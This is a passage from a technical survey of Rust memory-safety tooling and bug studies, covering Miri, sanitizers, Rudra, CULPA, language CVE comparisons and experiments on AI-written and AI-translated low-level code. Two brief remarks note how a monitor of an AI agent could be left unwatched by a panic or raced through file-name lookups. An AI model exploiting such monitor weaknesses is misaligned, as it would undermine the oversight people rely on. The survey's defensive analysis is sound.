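Researchers disagree about how much harm a breach can do today. Momeu and Sen write that aliasing violations do not corrupt memory with current compilers, and they list such bugs separately. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample. A function receives an owning pointer and a raw pointer to the same byte. It checks that the byte is 0 and writes 42 through the raw pointer. If the owning pointer does not then read 42, the function frees the memory. Without optimisation, the owning pointer reads 42 and the function does not free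 the memory. An optimising compiler assumes that the byte is still 0, so the program frees the memory inside the function and again when the owning pointer goes out of scope. The example is contrived and does not show how often this happens in real code, but it refutes Momeu and Sen's general claim.

### How Miri checks a run

Miri, the interpreter that the Rust project distributes with its nightly compiler, can check a program against either model. It executes the compiler's intermediate form of the program one step at a time, with optimisations turned off because they might remove undefined behaviour before Miri reaches it. According to *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter records whether the program has initialised each byte and which threads last used it. It also records the block of memory that each pointer came from, known as the pointer's provenance.

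With these records, Miri catches both bad reads that `grow` makes possible in `Buffer`: `get(6)` on the full buffer and `get(3)` on the half-full one. Neither error message points to `grow`, so the programmer still has to find out how the length became wrong.

Tracking provenance catches errors that checking addresses alone would miss. One of the paper's examples takes a pointer to a variable `y`, adds the distance from `y` to another variable `x`, and writes through the result. The resulting address is that of `x`, which is valid memory. But the pointer came from `y`, so the compiler assumes that the write cannot change `x`, and the optimised program keeps using the old value. Miri tracks provenance and rejects the write.

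Miri also reports data races and invalid values, such as a `bool` that holds 255. The tool's documentation, Rust's *Miri*, also lists misaligned accesses and misuse of built-in operations, such as copying between overlapping ranges with a function that forbids overlap.

Jung and colleagues call Miri the first tool that can find all de facto undefined behaviour in deterministic Rust programs. "De facto" refers to what current compilers assume. A program is deterministic if it can run in only one way. Programs with several threads usually aren't deterministic, and neither are programs whose behaviour depends on where the system places their data in memory. For these programs, Miri picks one of the possible executions at random and can repeat the run with different random seeds. It found a simple data race in about 90% of executions, but a subtle fault in one of the standard library's locks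 in only about 5%.

For their evaluation, the team downloaded the 100,778 Rust libraries with the most recent downloads and ran their tests for 11 days on a 32-core machine. After they dropped libraries that did not build or had no tests, 59,136 remained.

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed | 1,103,741 of 1,569,485 | 70.3% |
| Tests that failed for any reason | 353,264 | 22.5% |
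| Tests that timed out | 112,480 | 7.2% |
| Libraries that passed completely | 30,651 of 59,136 | 51.8% |
| Libraries with undefined behaviour in at least one test | 4,595 | 7.8% |
| Libraries stopped by an unsupported operation | 12,853 | 21.7% |

The 4,595 libraries triggered undefined behaviour in tests that their own authors had written. Miri checks Stacked Borrows by default, so the count probably includes some code that Tree Borrows would accept, but aliasing is unlikely to explain most of the cases. In the Tree Borrows experiment, 10,311 tests had undefined behaviour even with both aliasing models switched off, compared with the 6,568 that Stacked Borrows rejected afterwards.

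The paper also describes eight bugs in real software, which the team offers as anecdotes rather than a systematic sample. In Rust's standard library for random numbers, the code read from misaligned addresses, with a comment explaining that x86 processors permit this. They do, but Rust forbids it on every processor, and the compiler may rely on that rule. The programmers had considered alignment and written a separate, correct version for other processors. The comment might have reassured a reviewer who knew x86 well.

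Miri's main practical weakness is that it is slow. On a small benchmark, it ran between 3,000 and 7,000 times slower than unoptimised machine code. Developers can tolerate this for short tests, often by reducing the number of iterations. But Miri is too slow for most fuzzing, which searches for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs.

### Faster checks with less information

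Sanitizers are much faster. The compiler inserts their checks into the program, which then runs as machine code with a slowdown of less than ten times. AddressSanitizer reports accesses outside a block or to freed memory, ThreadSanitizer reports data races, and MemorySanitizer reports uses of uninitialised data. AddressSanitizer would catch `get(6)` on the full buffer but not `get(3)` on the half-full one.

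These sanitizers insert their checks late, into a form of the program that C and Rust compilers share. This lets them follow an error from one language into the other, but by then much of the Rust-specific information is gone. None of them checks provenance or whether a `bool` holds a valid value. The Rust compiler may also have optimised away a faulty operation before the sanitizer could add a check. The program then passes, but a later version of the compiler may translate it differently and bring the fault back.

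These sanitizers do not work inside an operating system kernel. Linux has its own versions, the Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN) and the Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer (KCSAN), which developers can use on the kernel's Rust code.

### Calls into foreign code

Miri's other weakness, which matters more for encapsulation boundaries, is that it cannot check what happens inside C or C++ libraries. A large share of unsafe Rust exists to call such libraries. Miri's developers have written replacements for many common system functions, and these replacements make up over a third of its source code, but they will never cover every C library.

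In *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024) present MiriLLI, a tool that joins Miri to an interpreter for compiled C and C++ code. When a Rust program calls a foreign function, MiriLLI translates the arguments, runs the function in the second interpreter and passes the result back. The researchers searched a September 2023 snapshot of Rust's public package registry and found 9,130 tests, from 957 libraries, that called foreign functions MiriLLI could execute.

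These tests exposed 46 distinct cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 of the 957 libraries, about 4%. Three of the bugs were in libraries with more than 10,000 downloads a day, and one was in a library that the Rust project maintains. Ninety tests violated Stacked Borrows, but 59 of those did not violate Tree Borrows. The sample contained only libraries that build the foreign code into the program by default, and the tests were the ones the libraries already had, so the 957 libraries probably contain more faults.

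Many of the bugs came from habits that are harmless in C. A C function may remove the `const` mark from a pointer and write through it, as long as the program originally declared the data changeable. In Rust, a pointer made from a read-only reference stays read-only even if the program converts it to another type. If a binding (a Rust library that wraps foreign code) passes such a reference to a C function that writes through it, the program has undefined behaviour, even though the C function may be valid C. Another habit is to pass a function a pointer to memory that the function should free. If a Rust function receives a mutable reference and frees the memory behind it, it breaks the rule that protects arguments until the function returns.

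McCormack and colleagues found foreign function declarations in only 2,516 Rust libraries (2.1% of those they examined), but 12,564 (10.4%) had a version that directly depended on one of those libraries.

BorrowSanitizer is designed to check the aliasing rules across languages without Miri's interpreter. According to Momeu and Sen, it adds checks to Rust code and to the C code linked into the same program, and detects Tree Borrows violations even when the offending access is in C.

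Yu and colleagues moved the checks into the processor. Their design, CapsLock, replaces plain pointers with capabilities, which are unforgeable pointers that carry the limits of the memory they may access. Whenever the program uses one capability, the hardware invalidates others that conflict with that use, much as a write in Stacked Borrows removes entries from the stack. The checks cover Rust, C and hand-written assembly because the processor executes all three. The Rust compiler has to add instructions that record borrowing, but the foreign code needs no changes.

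The team tested CapsLock in an emulator, since no such processor exists yet. CapsLock passed 99.7% of the existing tests in the 100 most popular Rust libraries, which suggests it raises few false alarms. In other libraries, whose foreign or assembly code Miri could not handle, it found eight previously unknown violations using only the libraries' normal tests. Maintainers have fixed several. The emulated version ran more than twice as fast as Miri on average, and in the team's comparison it caught every bug that AddressSanitizer and ThreadSanitizer caught, as well as others.

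| Tool | What it detects | Foreign code | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miri | nearly all undefined behaviour in Rust code, including aliasing violations | only system functions that it reimplements | errors inside C and C++ libraries; thread timings it does not try |
| AddressSanitizer | accesses outside a block or to freed memory | yes | uninitialised data, data races, invalid values, aliasing violations |
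| ThreadSanitizer | data races | yes | other memory errors, invalid values, aliasing violations |
| KASAN and KCSAN | memory errors and data races in the Linux kernel | yes, the kernel's C code | Rust's rules on values and aliasing |
| BorrowSanitizer | violations of Tree Borrows | yes, if statically linked | violations in foreign code that the program loads separately |
| CapsLock | violations of ownership, borrowing and aliasing rules | yes, including assembly | invalid values; it exists only in emulation |

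### Callers that nobody has written

All these tools check only the runs that somebody starts. *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)* (2025), a blog post that introduced the evaluation paper, explains that a program that passes Miri should compile correctly with today's compiler. The program may still have undefined behaviour under future rules, and if it can run in more than one way, another run may fail. Trying more random seeds helps, but some executions may always remain untested.

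A clean run is even weaker evidence that an interface is sound, because soundness is a claim about all possible callers. Momeu and Sen give an example from `ssh2`, a binding to a C library for secure connections. One of its functions returns text listing the ways a user may log in. The C library owns the buffer that holds this text and frees it the next time a program calls the function. A program that calls the function once and prints the text runs without error under any tool, but one that calls it twice and then prints the first result reads freed memory, even though it contains no unsafe code. AddressSanitizer is designed to catch this kind of error, but it can do so only if somebody thinks to make the second call before using the first result.

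A library's tests mostly use it as its authors intended, and this is at least as likely when an AI model writes both the library and the tests. If the model's code doesn't account for the C library reusing its buffer, the model's tests are unlikely to exercise that reuse, and more tests of the same kind would add little.

Some tools generate the missing callers automatically. Jung and colleagues mention two, SyRust and Crabtree, which produce programs that satisfy a library's types and run them in Miri. Both have found new bugs this way. Momeu and Sen object that such generators leave out libraries that depend on foreign code, and that the rule a caller must break is often not in any function signature. A caller can't tell from the types in `ssh2` when the C library frees its buffer, so whoever writes the failing program has to learn this from the C code or its documentation. AI agents can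 read these, but Momeu and Sen found that the agents seldom confirmed their findings with a sanitizer unless told to.

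## Studies of bugs in published Rust libraries

*RUDRA* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a program, Rudra, that searches a library's source code for three mistakes programmers make around unsafe code. Rudra doesn't run the code, so it avoids the problem of missing callers. The team used it to check all 43,000 packages (published libraries and programs) that Rust's public registry held in July 2020. AI coding assistants were not yet in general use, so the results reflect how well people write such code.

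### Three mistakes

A function may leave data half updated while it calls code that might panic. The compiler inserts the clean-up code that runs after a panic, so the programmer has to reason about execution paths that do not appear in the source.

Rust's own `String` type had a bug of this kind in `retain`, which keeps only the characters for which the caller's function returns true. A Rust string must always be valid UTF-8, an encoding in which `0` takes one byte and `è` takes two. The following program makes `retain` delete the first character, keep the second and panic at the third:

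```rust
let mut text = String::from("0è0");
let mut calls = 0;
text.retain(|_| {
    calls += 1;
    match calls {
        1 => false,
        2 => true,
        _ => panic!(),
    }
});
```

After a deletion, `retain` moved each character it kept to the left to close the gap:

| Step | Bytes of the string (hexadecimal) | Recorded length |
|---|---|---|
| start | 30 C3 A8 30 | 4 |
| delete the first `0` | 30 C3 A8 30 | 4 |
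| keep `è` and move it left | C3 A8 A8 30 | 4 |
| panic | C3 A8 A8 30 | 4 |

The second A8 is left over from the old position of `è` and makes the string invalid. A program that recovers from the panic still has this string. Other library functions assume that every string is valid UTF-8, so using this one can cause a memory error. The repaired version of `retain` sets the length to zero before the loop and restores it afterwards. A panic now leaves an empty string, which loses the text but is safe.

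Programmers also trust code that the caller supplies. The standard library's `join`, which connects pieces of text with a separator, read the text of each piece twice, first to add up the lengths and then to copy the bytes. Bae and colleagues wrote a type that returns `123456` on the first read and `0` on the second. For three such pieces and the separator `-`, `join` reserved 20 bytes and wrote five, but returned a string with a recorded length of 20. The last 15 bytes were uninitialised memory. The fix sets the length to the number of bytes written. Reviewers had missed the bug because the second read was inside a macro, a template that the compiler expands into code.

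The remaining mistake is a wrong promise about threads. The compiler usually infers `Sync` and also `Send`, which permits moving a value to another thread. For a type that contains a raw pointer, the programmer must make these promises in an unsafe declaration. Rust's official `futures` library had a guard that gave access to a value derived from the data behind a lock. Its declaration required the locked data to be safe to share, but required nothing of the derived value. Safe code could therefore derive an `Rc` and let two threads change its reference count at the same time. The fix required the derived value to be safe to share too.

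The bug is hard to see in review because the declaration and the function that derives the value are not next to each other in the file. Bae and colleagues also note that a programmer who doesn't know about such a declaration can later add a method that is not thread-safe. The method then makes the type unsound without any new unsafe code, as `grow` does to `Buffer`.

### What the scan found

To find the first two mistakes, Rudra looks for data on which unsafe code has bypassed the ownership rules, for instance by extending a vector over uninitialized memory. It then checks whether the data can reach a call whose code depends on a type chosen by the caller. Rudra assumes that any such call may panic or misbehave, which is fair because a sound interface has to cope with every caller. To check promises about thread safety, it compares each declaration with the type's functions. For example,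 if a function hands out a shared reference to the content, the content must be `Sync`.

The scan took 6.5 hours on a 32-core machine. Rudra could not analyze about 22% of the packages, mostly because they did not compile with its version of the compiler. The team inspected all 2,390 reports by hand, at roughly 150 an hour, and reported 264 previously unknown bugs in 145 packages. These led to 76 entries in CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and 112 advisories in RustSec, the Rust community's own database. By September 2021 they made up 51.6% of all memory-safety bugs reported to RustSec since 2016.

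Two of the bugs were in the standard library, one was in the compiler and one was in `futures`. Experts write and review all three. In the 30 most popular affected packages, the bugs had existed for more than three years on average.

The 145 packages are about 0.4% of the 33,000 that Rudra could analyse. But only packages that use unsafe code directly could have such a bug, and these make up 25–30% of the registry. If the same share holds for the analysed packages, Rudra found a new bug in 1.5% to 1.8% of those that could have one. The true share is higher, because Rudra looks for only three mistakes and misses any that depend on how several functions interact. At its strictest setting, about half of its reports were correct. One false alarm concerned a function that duplicates a value and then runs code supplied by its caller. A panic in that code could lead to a double free, but the function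 prevents this with a guard that ends the whole program if a panic occurs. Rudra did not analyse the guard.

Bae and colleagues ran the existing tests of six affected packages in Miri, which found none of the nine bugs that Rudra had reported there. They also ran the fuzzers that came with six packages for 24 hours each, with sanitizers enabled, and found none of the eight bugs reported in those packages. Such bugs are easy to miss because a generic function (one that works with many types) is unsound if it misbehaves for even one permitted type, but a test tries only particular types. For example, the `claxon` library passes uninitialised memory to a reader that the caller supplies, but its fuzzer always used a reader that never read from that memory.

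The team then tried to use a memory-safety bug to break the isolation between drivers in Tock, an operating system for small devices. Tock runs untrusted drivers, called capsules, and relies on Rust's rules to keep them apart. The researchers had found a bug by hand in one of the standard library's iterators, and they needed one hour to write a capsule that used it to read and write other capsules' private memory. They concluded that it was not yet practical to build a security mechanism on Rust's safety guarantee alone. Because the bug was in the standard library, a review of Tock's own code would not have found it.

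### How safe code takes part

Other researchers collected 186 memory-safety bugs that people had already reported. All but one required unsafe code, and the exception was a compiler fault, like the soundness holes described earlier. Many of the 186 were mild, in that they made an interface unsound without causing harm in any program.

For *Understanding and Detecting Real-World Safety Issues in Rust*, Qin, Chen and colleagues inspected 70 memory bugs by hand. The bugs came from two operating systems, a browser, a database, a blockchain program, five popular libraries and two vulnerability databases. All 70 involved unsafe code, but most also involved safe code. The mistakes tended to be in safe code that programmers wrote without enough attention to the unsafe code that depended on it.

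They also studied 100 concurrency bugs and 110 unexpected panics. Every concurrency bug that left threads stuck was in safe code, and so were almost all the panics. Neither kind corrupts memory, but both can stop a program, and attackers can use panics to take a service down. A monitor that stops this way could leave the program it was supposed to check unwatched for a time.

Rao and colleagues, whose audit formula appeared earlier, studied how four operating systems written in Rust wrap their unsafe code. They drew each project as a graph of unsafe functions, their callers and the constructors of the types involved. They then divided the graph into small units that an auditor can check separately. Each unit fits one of nine patterns, depending on which functions are safe and which constructors are involved. If a safe method m calls an unsafe function u and the constructor c of m's type is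 itself unsafe, the formula becomes

RS(u) ⊆ VS(m) ∪ RS(c) ∪ VS(c)

The new term RS(c) contains the conditions that callers of the constructor must meet. Suppose a constructor accepts a raw address and its contract requires the address to point to 4,096 usable bytes. A safe method can then read byte 100 without further checks, because whoever created the value has already promised that the byte exists.

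In the four projects, the team found that developers sometimes forgot to document an unsafe constructor's conditions. An auditor then has no conditions to use for RS(c) and must guess what the developer intended. Developers also overlooked the literal constructor, which bypasses the unsafe one. In the example, code with access to the fields could store an address that points to nothing, and the safe method would still read byte 100.

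Source code cannot show whether a programmer misjudged a condition or never thought of it. The distinction affects the remedy, because a better explanation of the contract might help someone who misunderstood it but not someone who never looked at it. *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) points out that most large studies of unsafe code analyse patterns in source files without speaking to the people who wrote them. Its researchers asked developers how they reason about memory safety when Rust calls foreign code, and which tools they use.

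### Broken contracts

*CULPA* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 memory-safety bugs from 39 RustSec advisories published between 2023 and 2025. In every case, the code violated a requirement that the standard library documents.

| Requirement that the code violated | Bugs |
|---|---|
| the access must stay inside the block | 27 |
| the memory must contain valid data | 26 |
| the address must be suitably aligned | 7 |
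| the pointer must not be null | 4 |

Many of these mistakes are simple. One library created an empty vector with room for `size` elements, then called `set_len(size)` without first filling them. This breaks the second half of the `set_len` contract quoted earlier and leaves the vector in the same state as a half-full `Buffer` after `grow`.

Two features of the sample weaken the finding that all 64 bugs violated documented requirements. First, Chen and colleagues exclude wrong implementations of unsafe traits, which include the false claims of thread safety that produced more than half of Rudra's 264 bugs. They argue that whoever defines such a trait sets its conditions, so a tool cannot reduce them to simple checks. Second, two of the 39 advisories account for 22 of the 64 bugs.

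The team converted the documentation into 228 machine-checkable specifications and built a tool, CULPA, to find violations. In the 1,000 most downloaded packages, it found 55 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, of which developers have confirmed 29. Popular packages still contained bugs that broke written rules, even though Rudra had scanned the whole registry in 2020 and other researchers had built several more analysers since.

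Tools that search for one kind of mistake have also kept finding new cases. Type confusion, for example, occurs when code treats the bytes of one type as those of another. One database library let safe code store a number and read it back as a `bool`, although most numbers are not valid `bool` values. The tool TypePulse found 71 new type-confusion bugs in the 3,000 most popular packages, more than RustSec had recorded in the previous five years. Developers confirmed 32 of them. In *Rusted Types*, Zhuang, Meng and Lyu (2026) then reported another 54 in the top 1,000.

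The number of known bugs therefore depends heavily on who has been looking, and for what. RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'memory-safety'* lists four packages that received advisories on 21 and 22 September 2026 for nearly the same fault, in which a destructor panics and the program then frees or uses memory it has already released. Somebody was probably searching for this pattern, since four independent discoveries in two days would be unlikely. By 6 November, RustSec had reached advisory number 452 for the year. According to a report on the security site Openwall (2026), a single AI-assisted audit of Rust packages had produced 63 findings by August, each confirmed by running code. A rise in advisories in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that Rust code is getting worse.

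These later samples also mix human-written and model-written code. By 2026 models were writing a large share of new code, and advisories rarely record whether a person or a model wrote the faulty line. Rudra's snapshot from July 2020 is old, but it is a cleaner baseline because it predates the widespread use of models to write code.

### The standard library in 2026

Bae, Rudra's lead author and now at Microsoft's FORGE Lab, returned to the standard library in November 2026 and reported several memory-safety bugs there. The lab had found them with an AI-driven scanner called Hyenas. He sorts them into three patterns of misplaced trust.

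| What the unsafe code trusted | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| that other code would not panic | `retain` (found by 2021) | leave the data in a harmless state before calling the other code |
| that the caller's implementation was correct | `join` (found by 2021) | check the result, or use only what the code has itself measured |
| that the underlying system behaved as expected | an operating system reports reading 600 bytes into a 512-byte buffer (hypothetical) | compare the reported number with the buffer's size |

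The first two patterns are the same as Rudra's. By 2026 the standard library's maintainers had known about both for at least five years, and Rust's official linter, which warns about suspicious code, already included two checks based on Rudra's methods. Bae concludes that the familiar patterns are still difficult. The standard library is among the most carefully reviewed Rust code, so knowing about a pattern is evidently not enough to keep it out.

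The third pattern is new. Rudra could not have detected it, because its method depends on calls whose code varies with the caller's types, and operating system calls don't vary this way. To find such a bug, an auditor has to know what the system may return in unusual cases, which means consulting manuals or the system's source code. The `ssh2` bug that Momeu and Sen described has a similar cause but involves a C library instead of the operating system. Bae regards bugs at the system boundary as "now within reach" of discovery.

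This pattern is especially relevant to sandboxes because much of their work is passing requests to an operating system and returning the results. Some of the values they handle come from the confined program, which may be able to set a length that the unsafe code fails to check.

### Comparing Rust with C and C++

Rust bug counts follow a stricter standard than C bug counts. If a C program crashes because it passed a bad pointer to `printf`, the standard function for printing text, nobody reports a bug in `printf`, because the caller is responsible for using it correctly. In Rust, soundness makes the author of a safe interface responsible for every use that compiles, including uses that no existing program contains, because callers have no safety contract to follow.

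Bae and colleagues found this standard practical to apply. They reported hundreds of bugs they had found with Rudra, and no developer replied that the behaviour was intended. With C libraries, researchers often have to ask the maintainers whether a problem is a bug in the library or a misuse of it.

The same standard distorts comparisons between languages. Kobzol's *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (2026) describes people who compare the two languages' CVE counts and conclude that Rust is not really memory-safe. without.boats' *What constitutes a vulnerability?* calls filing such entries for Rust libraries silly at best and harmful at worst. Its example is `str::repeat`, which repeats a text a given number of times. For several versions, the function mishandled integer overflow and could reserve too little memory if the total length did not fit in an integer. The entry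 recorded only that a programmer could write a call that triggered this bug. A C function with the same weakness might get no entry, or one for each program in which somebody exploited it.

Counting vulnerabilities in software that people use avoids some of these problems. Chen and colleagues cite Google's Android developers, who report that the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities (their number relative to the amount of code) is a thousand times lower in Rust code than in equivalent C and C++ code.

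Factors other than the language could contribute to this gap. Rust code in Android is newer, so attackers and researchers have had less time to examine it, and the engineers who adopted Rust early may have been unusually careful. These factors could explain a severalfold difference, but are unlikely to explain a thousandfold one. The compiler's checks are the obvious explanation for most of the gap.

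But the Android figure is an average over all of the Rust code, most of which is safe, so it is a poor measure of the risk in a line inside the encapsulation boundary. If, for illustration, 2% of the lines were inside such boundaries and all of the vulnerabilities came from them, those lines would have 50 times the average density, and their advantage over C would shrink from a thousandfold to twentyfold. The Android record therefore offers some reassurance to a team that asks a model to write a whole application in Rust, but less to one that asks for a new memory allocator, because nearly all of that work is in the kind of code where the vulnerabilities are concentrated.

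None of these studies provides an error rate for that kind of code. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many unsafe functions people wrote and how many of those were wrong. Rudra's team counted 330,000 functions in the registry that wrap unsafe code, but nobody has checked them all. Public packages also include abandoned experiments and leave out private code, so even a complete count would not give the error rate of an experienced team.

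### Faults that memory safety does not touch

In April 2026, Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, disclosed 44 CVEs in uutils, a Rust rewrite of the basic Unix commands, such as `cp` for copying files and `rm` for deleting them. According to corrode's *Idiomatic Rust*, experienced programmers had written the code, and neither the borrow checker nor the linter caught any of the bugs.

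The largest group consists of races over file names. A program checks something about a file by name and then uses the name again to act on the file. The code below, a made-up example of the pattern, is meant to change a file's permissions only if the file belongs to a certain user:

```rust
if fs::metadata(path)?.uid() == user {      // first lookup of the name
    fs::set_permissions(path, new_mode)?;   // second lookup
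}
```

The operating system looks up the file name again each time the program uses it. An attacker who can write to the directory can wait for the check to succeed and then replace the file with a symbolic link, which redirects the name to another file. If the program runs with administrator's rights, it then changes the permissions of a file that the attacker had no right to change. The program contains no undefined behaviour, and every function in it meets its memory-safety guarantees.

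A safer version looks up the name once and then works with the open file:

```rust
let file = File::open(path)?;               // the only lookup
if file.metadata()?.uid() == user {
    file.set_permissions(new_mode)?;
}
```

`file` still refers to the same file whatever happens to the name after the first line. According to corrode, the standard library makes the mistake easy because the convenient functions programmers try first all take a name and look it up again. Because of these races in the Rust replacements, Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the older GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, even though they are written in C, which is not memory-safe.

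The bug in `join` has the same structure, since both programs check something twice and assume that the result has not changed. In `join`, a different second result leads to undefined behaviour, so Rust's definition of soundness covers the bug, and Miri can detect it if a test supplies a suitable type. With file names, the program remains valid but does the wrong thing. A monitor that approves an AI agent's file access by name and then lets the agent open the file itself has this fault even if the monitor is written entirely in safe Rust.

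## Controlled tests of low-level code written by AI models

The surveys of published libraries give no error rate for unsafe code. An experiment can, because researchers set the tasks and check every answer. Several teams have run such experiments on code from AI models, but they measured different outcomes, such as whether the code compiles, passes its tests, or has a sound interface.

The faulty `Buffer` compiles and can pass its tests, but it is unsound. If all its functions immediately stopped the program, it would be sound but useless.

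### The same C++ tasks for models and people

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared C++ programs that models and people wrote for the same 851 competitive-programming tasks. The C++ compiler enforces no safe subset of the language, so a mistake anywhere in a program can corrupt memory, as it can in unsafe Rust. The models were Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, released between November 2024 and March 2025. Each model wrote three programs per task, in a single reply and without running any code, which produced 7,223 usable programs. The 1,695 human solutions came from a 2021 collection that predates the wide use of AI coding assistants.

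The team checked every program in four tiers. They first ran the public tests, where a task had any, then repeated them with AddressSanitizer and a second sanitizer that detects other undefined behaviour in C++. Two static analysers, cppcheck and clang-tidy, searched the source for suspicious patterns. Finally, ESBMC, a bounded model checker, translated each program into logical formulas and searched for inputs that would make it fail, following each loop for at most ten iterations.

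| Check | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Adjusted odds ratio, AI to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| cppcheck | 38.3% | 45.1% | 0.68 |
| sanitizers | 9.3% of those that compiled | 2.6% of those that compiled | 2.15 |
| ESBMC | 56.9% of those it could decide | 60.1% of those it could decide | 0.75 |

The odds are the number of flagged programs divided by the number of unflagged ones. The ratios account for programs that share a task. The cppcheck ratio also adjusts for program length, and the sanitizer ratio for the share of tests passed. By these figures, the odds of being flagged are about twice as high for the models' code as for human code under the sanitizers, and somewhat lower under the other two tools.

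The tools disagree because they check different inputs. One program by Gemma computes `n - 1`, which overflows if `n` is the smallest possible integer. ESBMC reported this, but the sanitizers did not, because no test used that number. Another Gemma program counts loop iterations in a variable that overflows after about two billion. The sanitizers caught this on three of eight tests, while ESBMC stopped after ten iterations and reported the program as safe. Of the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both. Most of cppcheck's warnings concerned code quality, and longer programs received more of them.

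The sanitizer results are more relevant for contest programs, since many of ESBMC's counterexamples use inputs that the task rules out. ESBMC's results are more relevant for code inside an encapsulation boundary, because a safe interface must handle every value a caller can pass. People did no better than the models by that standard, but contest programmers have no reason to guard against excluded inputs, and ESBMC reached a verdict on only 39.9% of the programs.

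The human programs also had an advantage that the regression does not remove, because a contest had already accepted them, possibly after several attempts, whereas the models' programs were first drafts. Of the programs that ran tests, 19% of the AI ones and 75% of the human ones passed them all. Among the programs that passed everything, the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 AI programs (1.8%) and 27 of 748 human ones (3.6%), which reverses the overall result. Mahmud and colleagues caution that these AI programs are a small, selected set, probably weighted towards easy tasks. Still, a team would normally merge only code that passes its tests, and for such code the experiment gives no evidence that the models did worse.

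Integer overflow accounts for much of the gap under the sanitizers, with 5.05 cases per 100 compiled AI programs and 0.66 per 100 human ones. Signed integer overflow is undefined behaviour in C++. In Rust, the program either stops or continues with a wrapped number, which compromises memory safety only if unsafe code relies on that number, as in the `str::repeat` bug. Writing past the end of allocated memory was about ten times as common in the AI programs (2.39 against 0.24 per 100), and that mistake is as dangerous in unsafe Rust as in C++.

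### Crashes and compiler errors in four languages

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), a study led from the University of Coimbra, collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or stopped with an error. Seven models had written them in Rust, C, C++ and Java for 1,651 contest problems. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, ranged from a small version of Qwen 2.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-oss 120B. An AI classifier sorted the errors by cause, and its labels exactly matched those of human experts for 81% to 91% of a sample, depending on the language and the kind of error.

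Rust had the most compilation failures, 23,416 compared with 12,304 for C. With the basic prompt, about one in six of the Rust errors broke the rules on ownership, borrowing or lifetimes. These errors take time to fix but do no damage, because the compiler rejects the program.

The runtime errors are more informative about unsafe code. With the same prompt, 1,603 Rust programs and 1,510 C programs failed because they used an index or address outside the valid range. The models made this mistake about as often in both languages, although the C figure probably leaves out cases that happened not to crash. In safe Rust, a bounds check stops the program, but in C, or in unsafe Rust that skips the check, the program may read or overwrite other data. A model with the same error rate is therefore more dangerous when it writes code inside the boundary than when it writes ordinary Rust.

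Telling the models what had gone wrong helped little. For every common type of execution error, feedback led to a program that passed all its tests in fewer than 10% of cases. Newer models that run and debug their own code would probably do better. Nogueira and colleagues had no human comparison group. They also studied only failures, so their counts give no failure rate and leave out any program that corrupted memory without stopping.

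### How much unsafe code translations keep

In many recent experiments, models translate C into Rust, and the original program defines the correct behavior. The simplest measure of safety is the amount of unsafe code left in the translation. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) counted the lines inside unsafe regions in translations by GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and o3-mini. In GPT-4-Turbo's final versions, the count fell from 114 to 1 for the program `split` and from 35 to 1 for `cat`.

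Low counts of unsafe code can mislead. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators measure the results of TRACTOR, a translation programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. They count operations that require unsafe code, such as following a raw pointer, instead of lines in unsafe blocks. Even so, they cannot tell automatically whether an operation was necessary. In one case, a team's translator produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that should have called it, but the wrapper did all the work itself. The measure would also miss the mistake in `grow`.

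A Rust module with no unsafe code is memory-safe if it compiles, apart from flaws in the compiler and faults in the libraries the module uses. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a translator that relies on this. It puts an instruction forbidding unsafe code at the top of every module and, if the result does not compile, tries again up to a set limit. But existing C code usually can't call such a module directly, and the wrappers that make this possible often need unsafe code. There is little of this unsafe code, but somebody still has to check it.

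### Tests that pass wrong translations

Most translation studies report the share of programs that pass the translator's own check. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, tested how reliable these checks are. He surveyed 34 systems that use language models, 11 of which had released both the C programs and their Rust translations in runnable form. He ran each pair on newly generated inputs and compared every output. He counted a difference only if the C program had no undefined behaviour on that input.

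All 11 systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the original program and its translation on an input that exposes the fault.

One system, C2SaferRust, produced a translation of the Unix command `tail` that misread its options. Given `tail -c 3`, it printed the last three lines of a file instead of the last three bytes. In another system, VERT, a model checker was supposed to prove that the Rust and C versions agreed for small inputs. The released code stopped the checker from reaching the comparison, so none of the 90 recorded successes showed that the versions agreed.

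These counts are minimums because the tests miss some bugs. When Hassnain planted bugs in translations that had agreed with the C code, his tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. Several of the translators date from 2024, so the defects are weak evidence about current models. The faulty checks are a more lasting problem, because tests that compare nothing would still need fixing even if the model improved.

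Newer models still make some mistakes of this kind. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol to translate C programs into safe, idiomatic Rust, then tried to prove that each translation behaves like the original. This exposed incorrect translations, including one that fails only on large inputs.

Comparing a translation's behaviour with that of the original C cannot establish soundness, and it can hide memory errors. In Hassnain's tests, C2SaferRust's version of `uniq` crashed with a memory fault, but he did not count the crash because the original C performs an undefined operation on every input. Excluding it is fair in a study of whether translations are faithful, but a study of soundness would have to investigate it.

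### Memory errors that survive translation

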